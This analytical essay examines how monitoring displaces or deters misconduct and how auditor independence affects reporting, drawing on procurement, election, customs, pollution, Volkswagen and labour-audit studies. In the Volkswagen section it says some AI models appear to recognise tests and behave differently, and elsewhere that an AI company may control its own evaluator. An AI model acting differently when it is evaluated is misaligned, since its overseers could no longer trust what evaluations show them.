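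Officials justified more than half of the additional direct contracts as emergency purchases. Such purchases made up about 1% of spending just below the cut-off and 4 to 5 percentage points more just above it. This justification is hard for an auditor to challenge afterwards, and an official can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. The audits do not seem to have caused real emergencies by taking up staff time. In a later survey of 213 procurement officers, the median officer had spent five hours on an audit, and fewer than 4% said an audit had ever delayed them enough to force an emergency purchase.

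In a further set of audits, covering 105 contracts, the comptroller's staff made about 51 checks per auction and found about 4.5 infractions, compared with 19 checks and 1.8 infractions per direct contract. Roughly one check in eleven found an infraction in both cases, so officials had not run the auctions any more carelessly. They could more than halve their recorded infractions, without taking any more care, by using direct contracts instead of auctions.

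Most direct contracts are legal, so the study does not show that misconduct increased. But the advantage existing suppliers gained does look like favouritism. Newcomers won about 17% of contracts just below the cut-off and 2 to 5 percentage points less just above it. Prices rose by 10% to 15%, but Gerardino and colleagues could estimate this only for some of the goods sold in comparable units, which together made up 2.2% of the value of purchases. Both a corrupt officer and a nervous one who wanted no surprises would favour familiar suppliers, as might the Indonesian project heads who hired more relatives when they expected an audit.

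The shift was about half as large in the second year, perhaps partly because officials elsewhere had also learned about auditing by then. Many bodies below the cut-off had their own audit the following year, and 80% of the surveyed officers said they learned about auditing from other public bodies.

### The next village and the next port

People tempted to cheat in elections often belong to a party that operates across a district and can send workers wherever no one is monitoring. Ghana's parties had a reason to start cheating before polling day, because a party that stuffs ballot boxes needs enough names on the register to keep turnout from exceeding 100%, which would invite a legal challenge. In 2008 the Electoral Commission expected to register about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some were people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but both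 main parties also drove supporters to registration centres, and each accused the other of registering people illegally.

For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups to send observers to randomly selected registration centres. They sorted 39 constituencies into groups of three, chose one from each group, and assigned observers to about a quarter of the local electoral areas in those 13 constituencies. The observers arrived unannounced, and their first visit usually lasted an hour or two. Ichino and Schündeln then compared how much the register had grown in each area since 2004.

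Within the chosen constituencies, the register grew by about 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer. But an area's register grew by 2.7 points more for each observed area within five kilometres, as one would expect if party workers saw an observer and drove on to the next centre. Ichino and Schündeln considered whether observers had instead made electoral officials stricter. That would not explain the faster growth nearby, and officials asked for identification about as often where observers had been (60%) as where they had not (56%).

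Observers may also have had a wider deterrent effect. Registration growth was a further 4.1 points lower throughout the chosen constituencies than in those without observers, though this difference is not statistically significant at conventional levels. If the estimate is accurate, an unobserved area with one observed neighbour still had less growth than an area in a constituency with no observers, while one with two observed neighbours had slightly more.

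At the 2012 election, the same coalition took part in a larger experiment. In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016) studied whether parties responded to observers by changing their methods as well as their locations. A party can add false votes for its own candidate or frighten away the other side's voters. The researchers sampled 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies. They randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its sampled stations, and randomly chose which of those stations received one.

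The researchers used turnout to measure fraud, reasoning that a randomly placed observer should not change how many real voters come. Turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at observed stations, and voter intimidation was 7 points less common, so parties did not replace fraud with intimidation at those stations. At stations without observers, the pattern depended on how competitive the constituency was. In closely fought constituencies, intimidation was 24 points more common under medium observer coverage than under low coverage, and 10 points more common under high coverage. In party strongholds, it was 11 to 12 points less common.

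Asunka and colleagues' explanation is that fraud requires the help of local officials. A party can find such officials throughout its stronghold, but only in a few places in areas where the parties are evenly matched. Intimidation requires only a few strong men. A party also has little reason to frighten voters in its stronghold, since most of them support it. The researchers had expected fraud to move to unobserved stations in the strongholds, but the evidence for that is weak. When observer coverage was high, suspiciously high turnout was 2.4 percentage points more common at those stations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

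The result for intimidation is statistically stronger, but there are reasons for caution. If observers displace intimidation to other stations, more observers should displace more of it, yet the increase was larger under medium coverage than under high. The baseline for closely fought areas comes from only five constituencies, where 4% of unobserved stations had reports of intimidation, a lower share than among observed stations nearby. The data on intimidation also cover 94% of the stations assigned an observer but only about half of the others. If the missing stations were unusually calm or unusually violent, the estimates could be substantially wrong.

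Importers in the Philippines switched to a different route and method of evading duty. The government paid private inspectors to check the value of goods from certain countries before shipment, to stop importers from understating it to pay less duty. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, and smugglers split their cargoes or understated their value to get below that limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compared imports from the nine countries covered by inspection with imports from all other countries.

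After the change, importers made less use of small shipments and instead sent goods through export processing zones, which are exempt from duty. The diverted trade was 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries. Diversion was greatest for goods with high tariffs and large volumes, so importers seem to have been avoiding the duty and not just the delay of an inspection.

Yang attributes this to the fixed cost of switching methods, such as the cost of setting up a front company. In his model, an importer who owes total duty *D* and evades a share *s* of it gains *Ds* − *γs*² − *F*, where *γ* measures how quickly the risks rise with *s* and *F* is the fixed cost. The most profitable share to evade is *D*/2*γ*, which yields *D*²/4*γ* − *F*. Suppose the old method has a *γ* of 10 and no fixed cost, the new one has a *γ* of 6.25 and a fixed cost of 2, and enforcement then doubles the old method's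 *γ* to 20.

| Total duty owed | Profit from old method, before → after | Profit from new method | Share of duty evaded, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 → 0.31 | −1 | 25% → 12.5% |
| 10 | 2.5 → 1.25 | 2 | 50% → 80% |

With these invented numbers, the crackdown halves evasion by the small importer, which owes little and keeps to the old method. The large importer, which owes more, pays to switch methods and then evades more than before. Whether the crackdown raises or lowers total evasion depends on how many importers there are of each kind.

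### Clean on the day

For years, many American monitors that measure fine particles in the air took a reading only once every six days, on dates the government published in advance. Eric Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Air near these monitors was about 1.6% worse on average on unmonitored days. The difference was larger when pollution was heavy and an area was at greater risk of breaching the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the improvement on those days.

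Issuing a warning that asks people to drive less is not misconduct, and a difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days does not prove that pollution was moved to other days. A factory that burns less coal every sixth day, when the air is monitored, reduces total pollution if it burns its usual amount on the other days, but not if it postpones the work until the day after. In both cases the official record makes the air look cleaner than it is.

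Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that weakened the emission controls outside regulators' tests. Regulators tested new models in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

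Outsiders exposed this by testing cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. Their 2014 report found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were not simply reading high. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but Californian officials tested the repaired cars and found emissions were still too high. The company admitted to the software only after the federal agency had declined to approve its diesel models for the following year.

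More laboratory tests would not have caught Volkswagen, because every car would have passed. Volkswagen shifted its excess emissions to times when the cars were not being tested, which also concealed them. This is possible whenever the subject of a test can recognise it, as some AI models appear to do.

Misconduct can also move to an earlier stage of an election. Ichino and Schündeln suggest that years of election-day observation may have pushed Ghana's parties towards abusing the voter register, though their experiment could not test this.

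### Does monitoring only move misconduct?

The Philippine reform comes closest to supporting the view that misconduct removed by monitoring in one place reappears in full elsewhere. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance stayed the same, but this does not show that it did, and the government had tightened one exemption while leaving another open. Yang notes that most earlier studies of crime found little or no displacement. He argues that displacement is likely to be large when enforcement targets just one of several methods and the others are cheap to run once an offender has set them up.

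The Ghanaian experiments are evidence against the sceptical view that monitoring only moves misconduct, because both tried to estimate the total effect. Ichino and Schündeln calculate that their observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, after allowing for those that moved. If observers had covered every constituency in the country in the same way, they calculate that the figure would have been 87,000, more than that year's presidential winning margin of under 50,000 votes. They caution that the constituencies were not a representative sample and that the effects might change at a larger scale.

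For the 2012 election, Asunka and colleagues compared all polling stations, observed or not, in constituencies with medium or high observer coverage with unobserved stations in constituencies with low coverage. High coverage reduced intimidation by 5.7 percentage points overall, and medium coverage reduced turnout by 5.6 points. The estimates for medium coverage's effect on intimidation and high coverage's effect on turnout also point to reductions, but could be due to chance. In strongholds, intimidation fell by 10 to 12 points.

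In closely fought constituencies, though, intimidation rose overall, by 10.9 points under medium observer coverage and 5.2 under high. These increases are statistically significant in Asunka and colleagues' own estimates, although they write that observers had no impact on violence in these constituencies. Turnout there was also about 9 points lower, at the edge of significance. If intimidation had only moved between polling stations, the total would not have risen, so parties may have intimidated voters to make up for the fraud that observers prevented. This is far from certain, because the baseline is only five constituencies. If it is right, monitoring did worse in these places than the sceptic predicts, unless one considers fraud more harmful than intimidation.

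Monitoring can also deter misconduct in places that are not monitored. Asunka and colleagues cite a study of Russian parliamentary elections by Enikolopov and colleagues that found less fraud at unobserved polling stations too. In Brazil, audits reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities. Monitoring therefore does not always just move misconduct elsewhere, although a particular scheme can.

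The usual comparison of monitored and unmonitored groups makes it hard to tell whether a scheme prevents misconduct or moves it elsewhere. Suppose there are ten incidents at every polling station, and observers at half the stations push four incidents from each to a station without observers. Observed stations would then have six incidents and the others 14, a difference of eight, although no incidents were prevented. If observers instead deter four incidents at each of their own stations and two at each of the others, the two groups would differ by only two, although the average fall is three. In Ghana's voter registration, displacement hid the effect of the observers. Ichino and Schündeln found no clear effect when they left neighbouring areas out of their calculation. One likely reason is that some of the displaced registrations ended up in other areas that had observers.

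To estimate a net effect, researchers therefore need a comparison group that displaced misconduct cannot easily reach. They also need to track the most likely alternatives to the monitored misconduct for long enough that people could find them, using measures that do not depend on the monitor. Where the misconduct changes form, they need a way to weigh one harm against another. None of these studies meets all these conditions.

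| Study | What the researchers could add up | Where misconduct could still have gone | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerardino and colleagues | Spending through each procedure | Bribes or favours within either procedure | Unknown for misconduct |
| Yang | Imports recorded by customs | Goods that bypassed customs entirely | No clear change |
| Ichino and Schündeln | Registrations across a constituency | Other constituencies, polling day | Probably a fall |
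| Asunka and colleagues | Turnout and intimidation on polling day | Other constituencies, earlier stages | A fall overall, a probable rise in intimidation in close contests |
| Zou | Pollution on all days | Areas without monitors | Cleaner monitored days, total uncertain |

The right remedy depends on where the misconduct moves. In the invoice example, auditors who imposed the same cost on bribes as on invoices would reduce total misconduct to 9.33, compared with 11.33 when they watch invoices alone. For Chile, Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the steps in each auction, looking harder at the reasons officials give for direct contracts, or auditing more often the bodies that use them most. Auditors who check fewer steps may miss some real faults. Ichino and Schündeln recommend placing observers more densely where displacement is likely, and sending more of them to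 voter registration. A regulator who suspects that misconduct is moving to unmonitored periods can stop publishing the monitoring dates.

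## Who chooses and pays the auditor

People who expect a monitor to report misconduct move it to places nobody monitors, but they have no need to if the monitor will see it and report that all is well. The state auditors in Java and Brazil did not depend on the villages and mayors they audited, but companies usually hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor.

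### The parts of independence

An auditor can depend on a company for her appointment, her pay or future work, and removing one kind of dependence does not always remove the others. A regulator may appoint the auditor while the company pays her, or the company may choose the auditor but pay a fee that the regulator sets. Even an auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays may hope that it will later hire her as a consultant.

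A company can also weaken an audit without influencing the auditor. If it sets the scope, it can keep an honest auditor away from the areas where she would find misconduct. If it controls publication, it can keep a truthful report from harming its reputation. In the deterrence formula, a company's control over the auditor's appointment, pay and future work lowers the chance of a truthful report (*r*), a narrow scope lowers the chance of examination (*a*), and secrecy lowers the chance of punishment (*s*). An AI company that hires its own evaluator may have all of these powers.

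### Why an auditor may side with the company

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) gives the standard account of how a supervisor comes to protect the people he supervises. It describes an organisation with three levels. An agent at the bottom does the work. A supervisor sees something of how well the agent does it and reports to a principal at the top, who sees much less. In an environmental audit, the agent is the factory, the supervisor is the auditor and the principal is the regulator.

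If the principal can observe every payment between the supervisor and the agent, she can pay the supervisor the same wage whatever he reports, and he then has no reason to lie. But if the agent can reward him in secret, he may have one. Tirole's example is an engineer who samples the pieces a worker has made and counts the faulty ones. If the worker loses pay for each fault, the two together earn more when the engineer understates the count, and they can divide the gain. In the extreme case, where the principal has no other sign of quality, the engineer's reports contain no information and she would do better not to employ him.

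Suppose a truthful report would cost a factory 100 in penalties. An auditor who lies has a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would cost him business worth 150, so his expected loss from lying is 30. Any bribe between 30 and 100 leaves both sides better off. To prevent the bribe, the regulator has to raise the auditor's expected loss above 100. If the chance of exposure stays the same, exposure would have to cost him more than 500.

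A factory that chooses its own auditor may not need to bribe him. If the auditor expects to lose future contracts worth 40 by reporting truthfully, he will lie without being asked, because 40 is more than 30. Having someone else choose the auditor removes this motive, but the factory could still bribe him.

Tirole thought most hidden rewards were not money, because a cash payment is easy to use as evidence. A defence contractor might instead give a job to a civil servant who once dealt with its contracts. The government can see the hire, but the contractor can always say it was based on talent. No court will enforce such an exchange of favours, so it depends largely on the two sides expecting to meet again. Tirole therefore expected organisations to keep these relationships short by moving supervisors around or bringing in outsiders such as consultants. He noted, however, that outsiders are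 expensive and often see less. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit annual environmental audits. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants and report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

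Plants could still choose their auditors. Under the ordinary scheme, they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Regulators, auditors and people at the plants told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable.

In two industrial regions, 473 small and medium-sized plants were subject to the rule. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010.

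| | Ordinary scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who set the scope | The audit rules | The audit rules |
| Who received the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| Checks on accuracy | Very few | Back-checks of a random fifth of readings |
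| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The ordinary audits were badly wrong. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Back-checks at plants under ordinary audits found 59% of readings over the limit and only 19% in that band. Cleaning up for the day of the audit would hardly explain so many readings just under the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, probably because it was cheaper to write down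 a passing figure than to take a measurement.

Across all pollutants, back-checks found about 44% of readings over the limit, while ordinary audits reported only about 16%. If honest mistakes were rare, auditors passed about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. The reform cut the share of all readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant from 29% to about 5%.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both schemes at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed scheme, which suggests that the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors.

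About six months after the last audit, plants in the reformed scheme were also polluting less than those in the ordinary scheme, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary scheme. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

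The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, but mostly not enough to comply, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore made breaches less severe, but not clearly less common.

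### Why no single reform gets the credit

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argued that the reforms depended on each other. With higher fees but no back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing figures. Back-checks alone would leave auditors competing for plants that prefer leniency. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

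There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed scheme fell gradually through the first year, as expected if the plants were cleaning up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. But every auditor in the reformed scheme became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so anything else that changed for them that season could have caused the jump.

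The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might weaken if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors, which is Tirole's collusion problem one level higher. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does. The regulator was persuaded, and in 2015 it issued new guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

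### What factory auditors write down

Clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check whether their suppliers obey codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories do not affect the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

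| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

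More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

Payment has an effect in the direction Tirole's account predicts, but it is only about 8%, compared with the 80% fall in false passes in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, because the Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditor, what the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. In the factory audits, the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so a supplier that paid had usually not sought out a lenient auditor. A buyer that needs its goods on time may also prefer a clean report. If so, audits that buyers paid for were biased too, and comparing them with audits that suppliers paid for understates the total bias.

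The result for returning auditors fits Tirole's warning about long relationships, but Short and colleagues suggest that auditors who know a factory may simply keep looking at the problems they found last time and miss new ones. The data don't show whether friendship or habit explains the result. There is also no back-check, so a higher count of violations could in principle come from auditors who are too strict. Short and colleagues treat more violations as a sign of a better audit, which is plausible because other research has often found auditors too lenient.

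Auditing companies said they assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and some preferred to send the same people back because it saved time. Few clients tried to influence which auditors were sent. A buyer could therefore ask for a well-trained team that had not visited the factory before, even if it could not change who paid for the audit.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed about 260 people. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that two inspectors had visited the factory and that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which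 the standard prohibited, trapped some of the workers.

The audits that buyers relied on did no better. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* includes a statement from a buyer that it had an independent third party audit the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings were left. The last of these audits was in December 2011. ECCHR, a legal organisation that has acted for the victims, describes the German discount chain KiK as the factory's main and perhaps only customer.

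Other explanations fit the known facts as well as a conflict of interest does. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, says that RINA had used a subcontractor, and quotes a worker who said the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. If he was right, an honest inspector might have passed the extinguishers. It is harder to explain how an honest inspector could have passed the barred windows, unless managers had altered those for the visit too.

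The audit report might settle whether the inspectors failed to look, were deceived or wrote down something false. In a reply that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published in 2018, RINA said that it could not release the report for legal reasons. The people who worked in the building had the most use for the report but little power to obtain it. RINA added that the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers had significantly revised the standard after the fire, especially on fire safety. The revision would help if the inspectors had faithfully followed a weak standard, but not if they had ignored a sound one.

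### Facebook's privacy assessor

Facebook also chose its own assessor, but its regulator's complaint was about the scope of the work. Under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that took effect in 2012, the company had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have a third party assess it every two years. The order, as quoted in a records request by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, required Facebook to identify reasonably foreseeable risks that it might collect, use or disclose people's data without authorisation, to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient, and to introduce reasonable controls.

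Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In its assessment of the two years to 11 February 2017, PwC said that Facebook had set up the privacy controls and that PwC staff had tested them by asking questions, observing and inspecting. In the first assessment, which covered 180 days to February 2013, PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". Facebook therefore wrote the description of the controls, and PwC judged whether they worked as described.

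An assessor can honestly test every control a company lists and still miss a serious problem. Suppose the company lists 20 controls on how its own employees handle data and none on what outside developers do with it. All 20 may work perfectly while a developer copies millions of profiles. To find the gap, the assessor has to ask which risks the list leaves out. That is harder than testing the listed controls, and the client has less reason to welcome it.

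In its 2017 assessment, PwC concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' privacy. By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million users, as EPIC pointed out when it obtained a redacted copy of the assessment in 2018. NDTV reported that the consultancy gained access to data during the two years the assessment covered.

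The FTC noticed some of the limits of these reports. In emails that EPIC later obtained through a lawsuit, FTC staff complained that the 2015 assessment did not show whether Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on the privacy programme. They raised a similar concern about the 2017 assessment. A regulator can tell the assessor to fill a repeated gap like this only if it has kept the power to set the scope of the assessment.

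None of this proves that PwC was biased in Facebook's favour. Assigning the assessor at random and paying it from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would have made it more independent. But if that assessor had received the same instructions, the result might well have been the same.

### Whether paid auditors can be kept honest

Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that an auditor sells credibility. An audit firm that signs a false report may please one client, but it risks losing the others if the report is exposed. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each worth 1 a year, and would lose one of them by reporting truthfully. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would drive away half of the remaining clients, lying costs the firm about 2.5 on average and saves it 1. For a firm with ten clients, lying saves the same amount but costs only about 0.2. This is why Duflo and colleagues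 accept that reputation should work better in markets where a few large firms do most of the audits.

The argument depends on clients wanting an auditor whom others believe. A company selling shares may want such an auditor, since investors will pay more if they trust its accounts. The owner of a polluting plant in Gujarat wanted a report that would satisfy the regulator, and an auditor there could profit from a reputation for leniency. But in a separate study of the same market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because owners whose plants complied anyway were willing to pay for proof.

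Reputation has not been enough in credit rating, a market with a few large agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Short and colleagues cite research that found auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client additional services. Competition ordinarily improves a service for the customer, which for an audit is often the organisation being examined.

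Legal liability could in principle make an auditor expect to lose more than it would gain from any bribe. But an injured person has to show what the auditor did, which is difficult when the report is secret. After the Karachi fire, campaigners brought a complaint against RINA under international guidelines for business conduct. Mediation produced an agreement that would have paid the families and required RINA to improve its audits, but the company refused to sign it, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

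The evidence for inspecting auditors is better, and some of it comes from plants in Gujarat that still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers made unannounced back-checks at some of these plants. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at plants of this kind. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. They think the firms had realised that somebody might check their work there too. If so, the fear of inspection improved reports even though the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

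The United States applies a similar idea to company accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), responsible for overseeing the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB decides who may carry out these audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the proposal did not become law. Duflo and colleagues take recent American history to show that even a very concentrated audit market needs regulatory oversight to keep reporting reliable.

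The number of faulty audits that PCAOB inspectors find, like other counts of recorded violations, cannot show how well inspection works. A convincing test would compare companies whose auditors the PCAOB can inspect with similar companies whose auditors it cannot, and would judge the audits by evidence the inspectors do not produce, such as later corrections to the accounts.

Compulsory rotation, which the former chairmen wanted, addresses the long relationships that worried Tirole. But Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were still common because the plant could choose another lenient firm afterwards. Rotation also has a drawback when the work is complicated, because a new financial auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an outside body could assign auditors to such clients for several years at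 a time.

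## Misconduct that outside inspectors seldom find

Even an auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays can miss a lot of misconduct. Some misconduct leaves nothing to examine. A foreman who warns a new worker that union members never get overtime violates most factory codes, but creates no document. Managers hide the evidence of other misconduct, for example by keeping a second set of wage books for visitors. In other cases nobody hides the evidence, but it belongs to a building, subsidiary or year that the auditor has no right to examine.

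Auditors also rarely read every record. Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 records are false and an auditor draws 50 at random. She has about a 23% chance of drawing at least one false record, and would have to draw 450 to raise that chance to 95%. She also has to recognise that a record she has drawn is false.

| | She reads 50 records | She reads every record in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| She recognises every false record she reads | 23% | 100% |
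| She recognises one false record in ten | 2.5% | 41% |
| The company keeps the false records out of the pool | 0% | 0% |

Real auditors do better than random sampling because they look for large or oddly timed payments. They do better still if someone tells them where to look. If a clerk mentions that the false records all concern one supplier with 20 invoices, the auditor can read those 20 and ignore the other 980. If the company has withheld the false records, she may never learn that they exist unless an insider tells her.

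### Fire exits and union members

Some breaches of labour codes are harder to see than others. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) studied suppliers to members of the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and campaign groups. Member companies require their suppliers to follow a common code. The researchers interviewed more than 400 workers at 23 sites supplying goods such as Indian garments, South African fruit and Costa Rican bananas. At most sites they found better fire safety, shorter hours, fewer child workers and more reliable payment of the minimum wage. They found less change in freedom of association (the right to form and join unions), discrimination, insecure employment and harsh treatment, and serious problems often remained.

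In an article the following year, Barrientos and Smith described this as a difference between outcome standards and process rights. Outcome standards concern a worker's conditions, such as her wage, her hours and usable fire exits. Process rights, such as the freedom to organise and freedom from discrimination, allow her to claim better conditions for herself. Barrientos and Smith concluded that codes had improved outcomes but done little for process rights.

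One exception came from a worker on a Costa Rican banana farm, who said supervisors now explained mistakes calmly, where they had sometimes scolded people like children. Barrientos and Smith warned that their choice of sites may have favoured progressive suppliers. If so, the improvements in safety and wages may not be typical, but the lack of progress on process rights is more striking, because it occurred even at progressive suppliers.

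Permanent workers gained most, while migrant and contract workers saw little change or had worse conditions. The Institute of Development Studies' *Corporate Codes of Labour Practice* (2009) likewise reports that codes often fail to reach casual, migrant and contract workers. Barrientos and Smith recommended that auditors interview every category of worker. An auditor who picks her interviewees from the factory's own payroll will not hear complaints from workers employed by a labour agency.

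In *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?*, Egels-Zandén and Lindholm (2015) analysed the Fair Wear Foundation's audits of 229 garment factories between 2004 and 2012, which were some of the most thorough available. The foundation is based in the Netherlands, and labour groups hold half the seats on its board. It sends three local specialists to each factory, who spend an average of nine and a half working days on the audit between them. They announce the visit in advance, but before it they interview workers away from the factory, without managers present. They also talk to local unions and other groups.

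| Problem | Share of factories where auditors recorded it |
|---|---|
| Health and safety | 100% |
| Working hours | 88% |
| Wages | 81% |
| Discrimination against women or men | 12% |
| Discrimination against union members, or interference in a union | 4% |
| Harassment | 2% |

The local groups had named harassment, sex discrimination and violations of union rights as high risks in these countries, along with unsafe buildings, low pay and long hours. The auditors found many problems with buildings, pay and hours, but hardly any of the other three. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm concluded that the auditors had probably missed many breaches of process rights. Nobody went back to the factories to count the breaches, so this conclusion rests on what local people expected and on other research that had found such breaches to be common. But the audits recorded wage violations in four out of five factories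 and union violations in only one out of 25, and it is hard to believe that the real difference was so large.

An auditor can photograph a locked fire exit and compare a payslip with the legal minimum, but she may not detect that a manager sacked a worker for organising a union if the file says he was often late. To show that lateness was a pretext, she would need to know who else was late, who else had joined the union and what happened to each of them. The workers who could tell her may be afraid to speak because they have to go on working there after she leaves. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm also cite research indicating that factories coach workers before audits and falsify records.

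The Fair Wear auditors visited 43 of the factories twice, on average 26 months apart. The number of faults they recorded per factory fell from 22.1 to 18.8, but most individual areas showed no clear change. The number of remarks on child labour fell significantly, and so did a score for problems with employment contracts. However, Egels-Zandén and Lindholm tested eight areas in three ways, and about one of those 24 tests would be expected to give a significant result by chance alone. Remarks in the category that covers union rights rose very slightly.

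The study had no comparison group of unaudited factories, so wider changes in the industry could explain the general improvement. Factories might also have learned to hide more. On the other hand, a factory may make its largest improvements before the first audit to win an order, and a comparison that starts with that audit would miss them. Many factories corrected the faults from their first audit while developing new ones elsewhere. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm suggest that auditors who mainly follow up old faults can therefore overestimate how much conditions have improved.

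Results for other companies vary even on outcome standards. Lindholm (2017) compares two studies. At Nike's suppliers, conditions improved in 20% of cases, got worse in 36% and did not improve in the other 44%. At suppliers to the computer company HP, they improved significantly in 12 of the 20 areas researchers examined. The Nike study used the company's own supplier ratings, which may have been unreliable.

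Mark Anner, who studies labour in global supply chains, had earlier found that Fair Labor Association audits seldom identified violations of freedom of association. He blamed the large role that companies played in running the association. The Fair Wear results suggest that this is not the full explanation, because labour groups had a strong role there and auditors still recorded few such violations. A vague standard is not to blame either, because the International Labour Organization has defined freedom of association clearly since the late 1940s and most company codes refer to its definition (Anner 2017).

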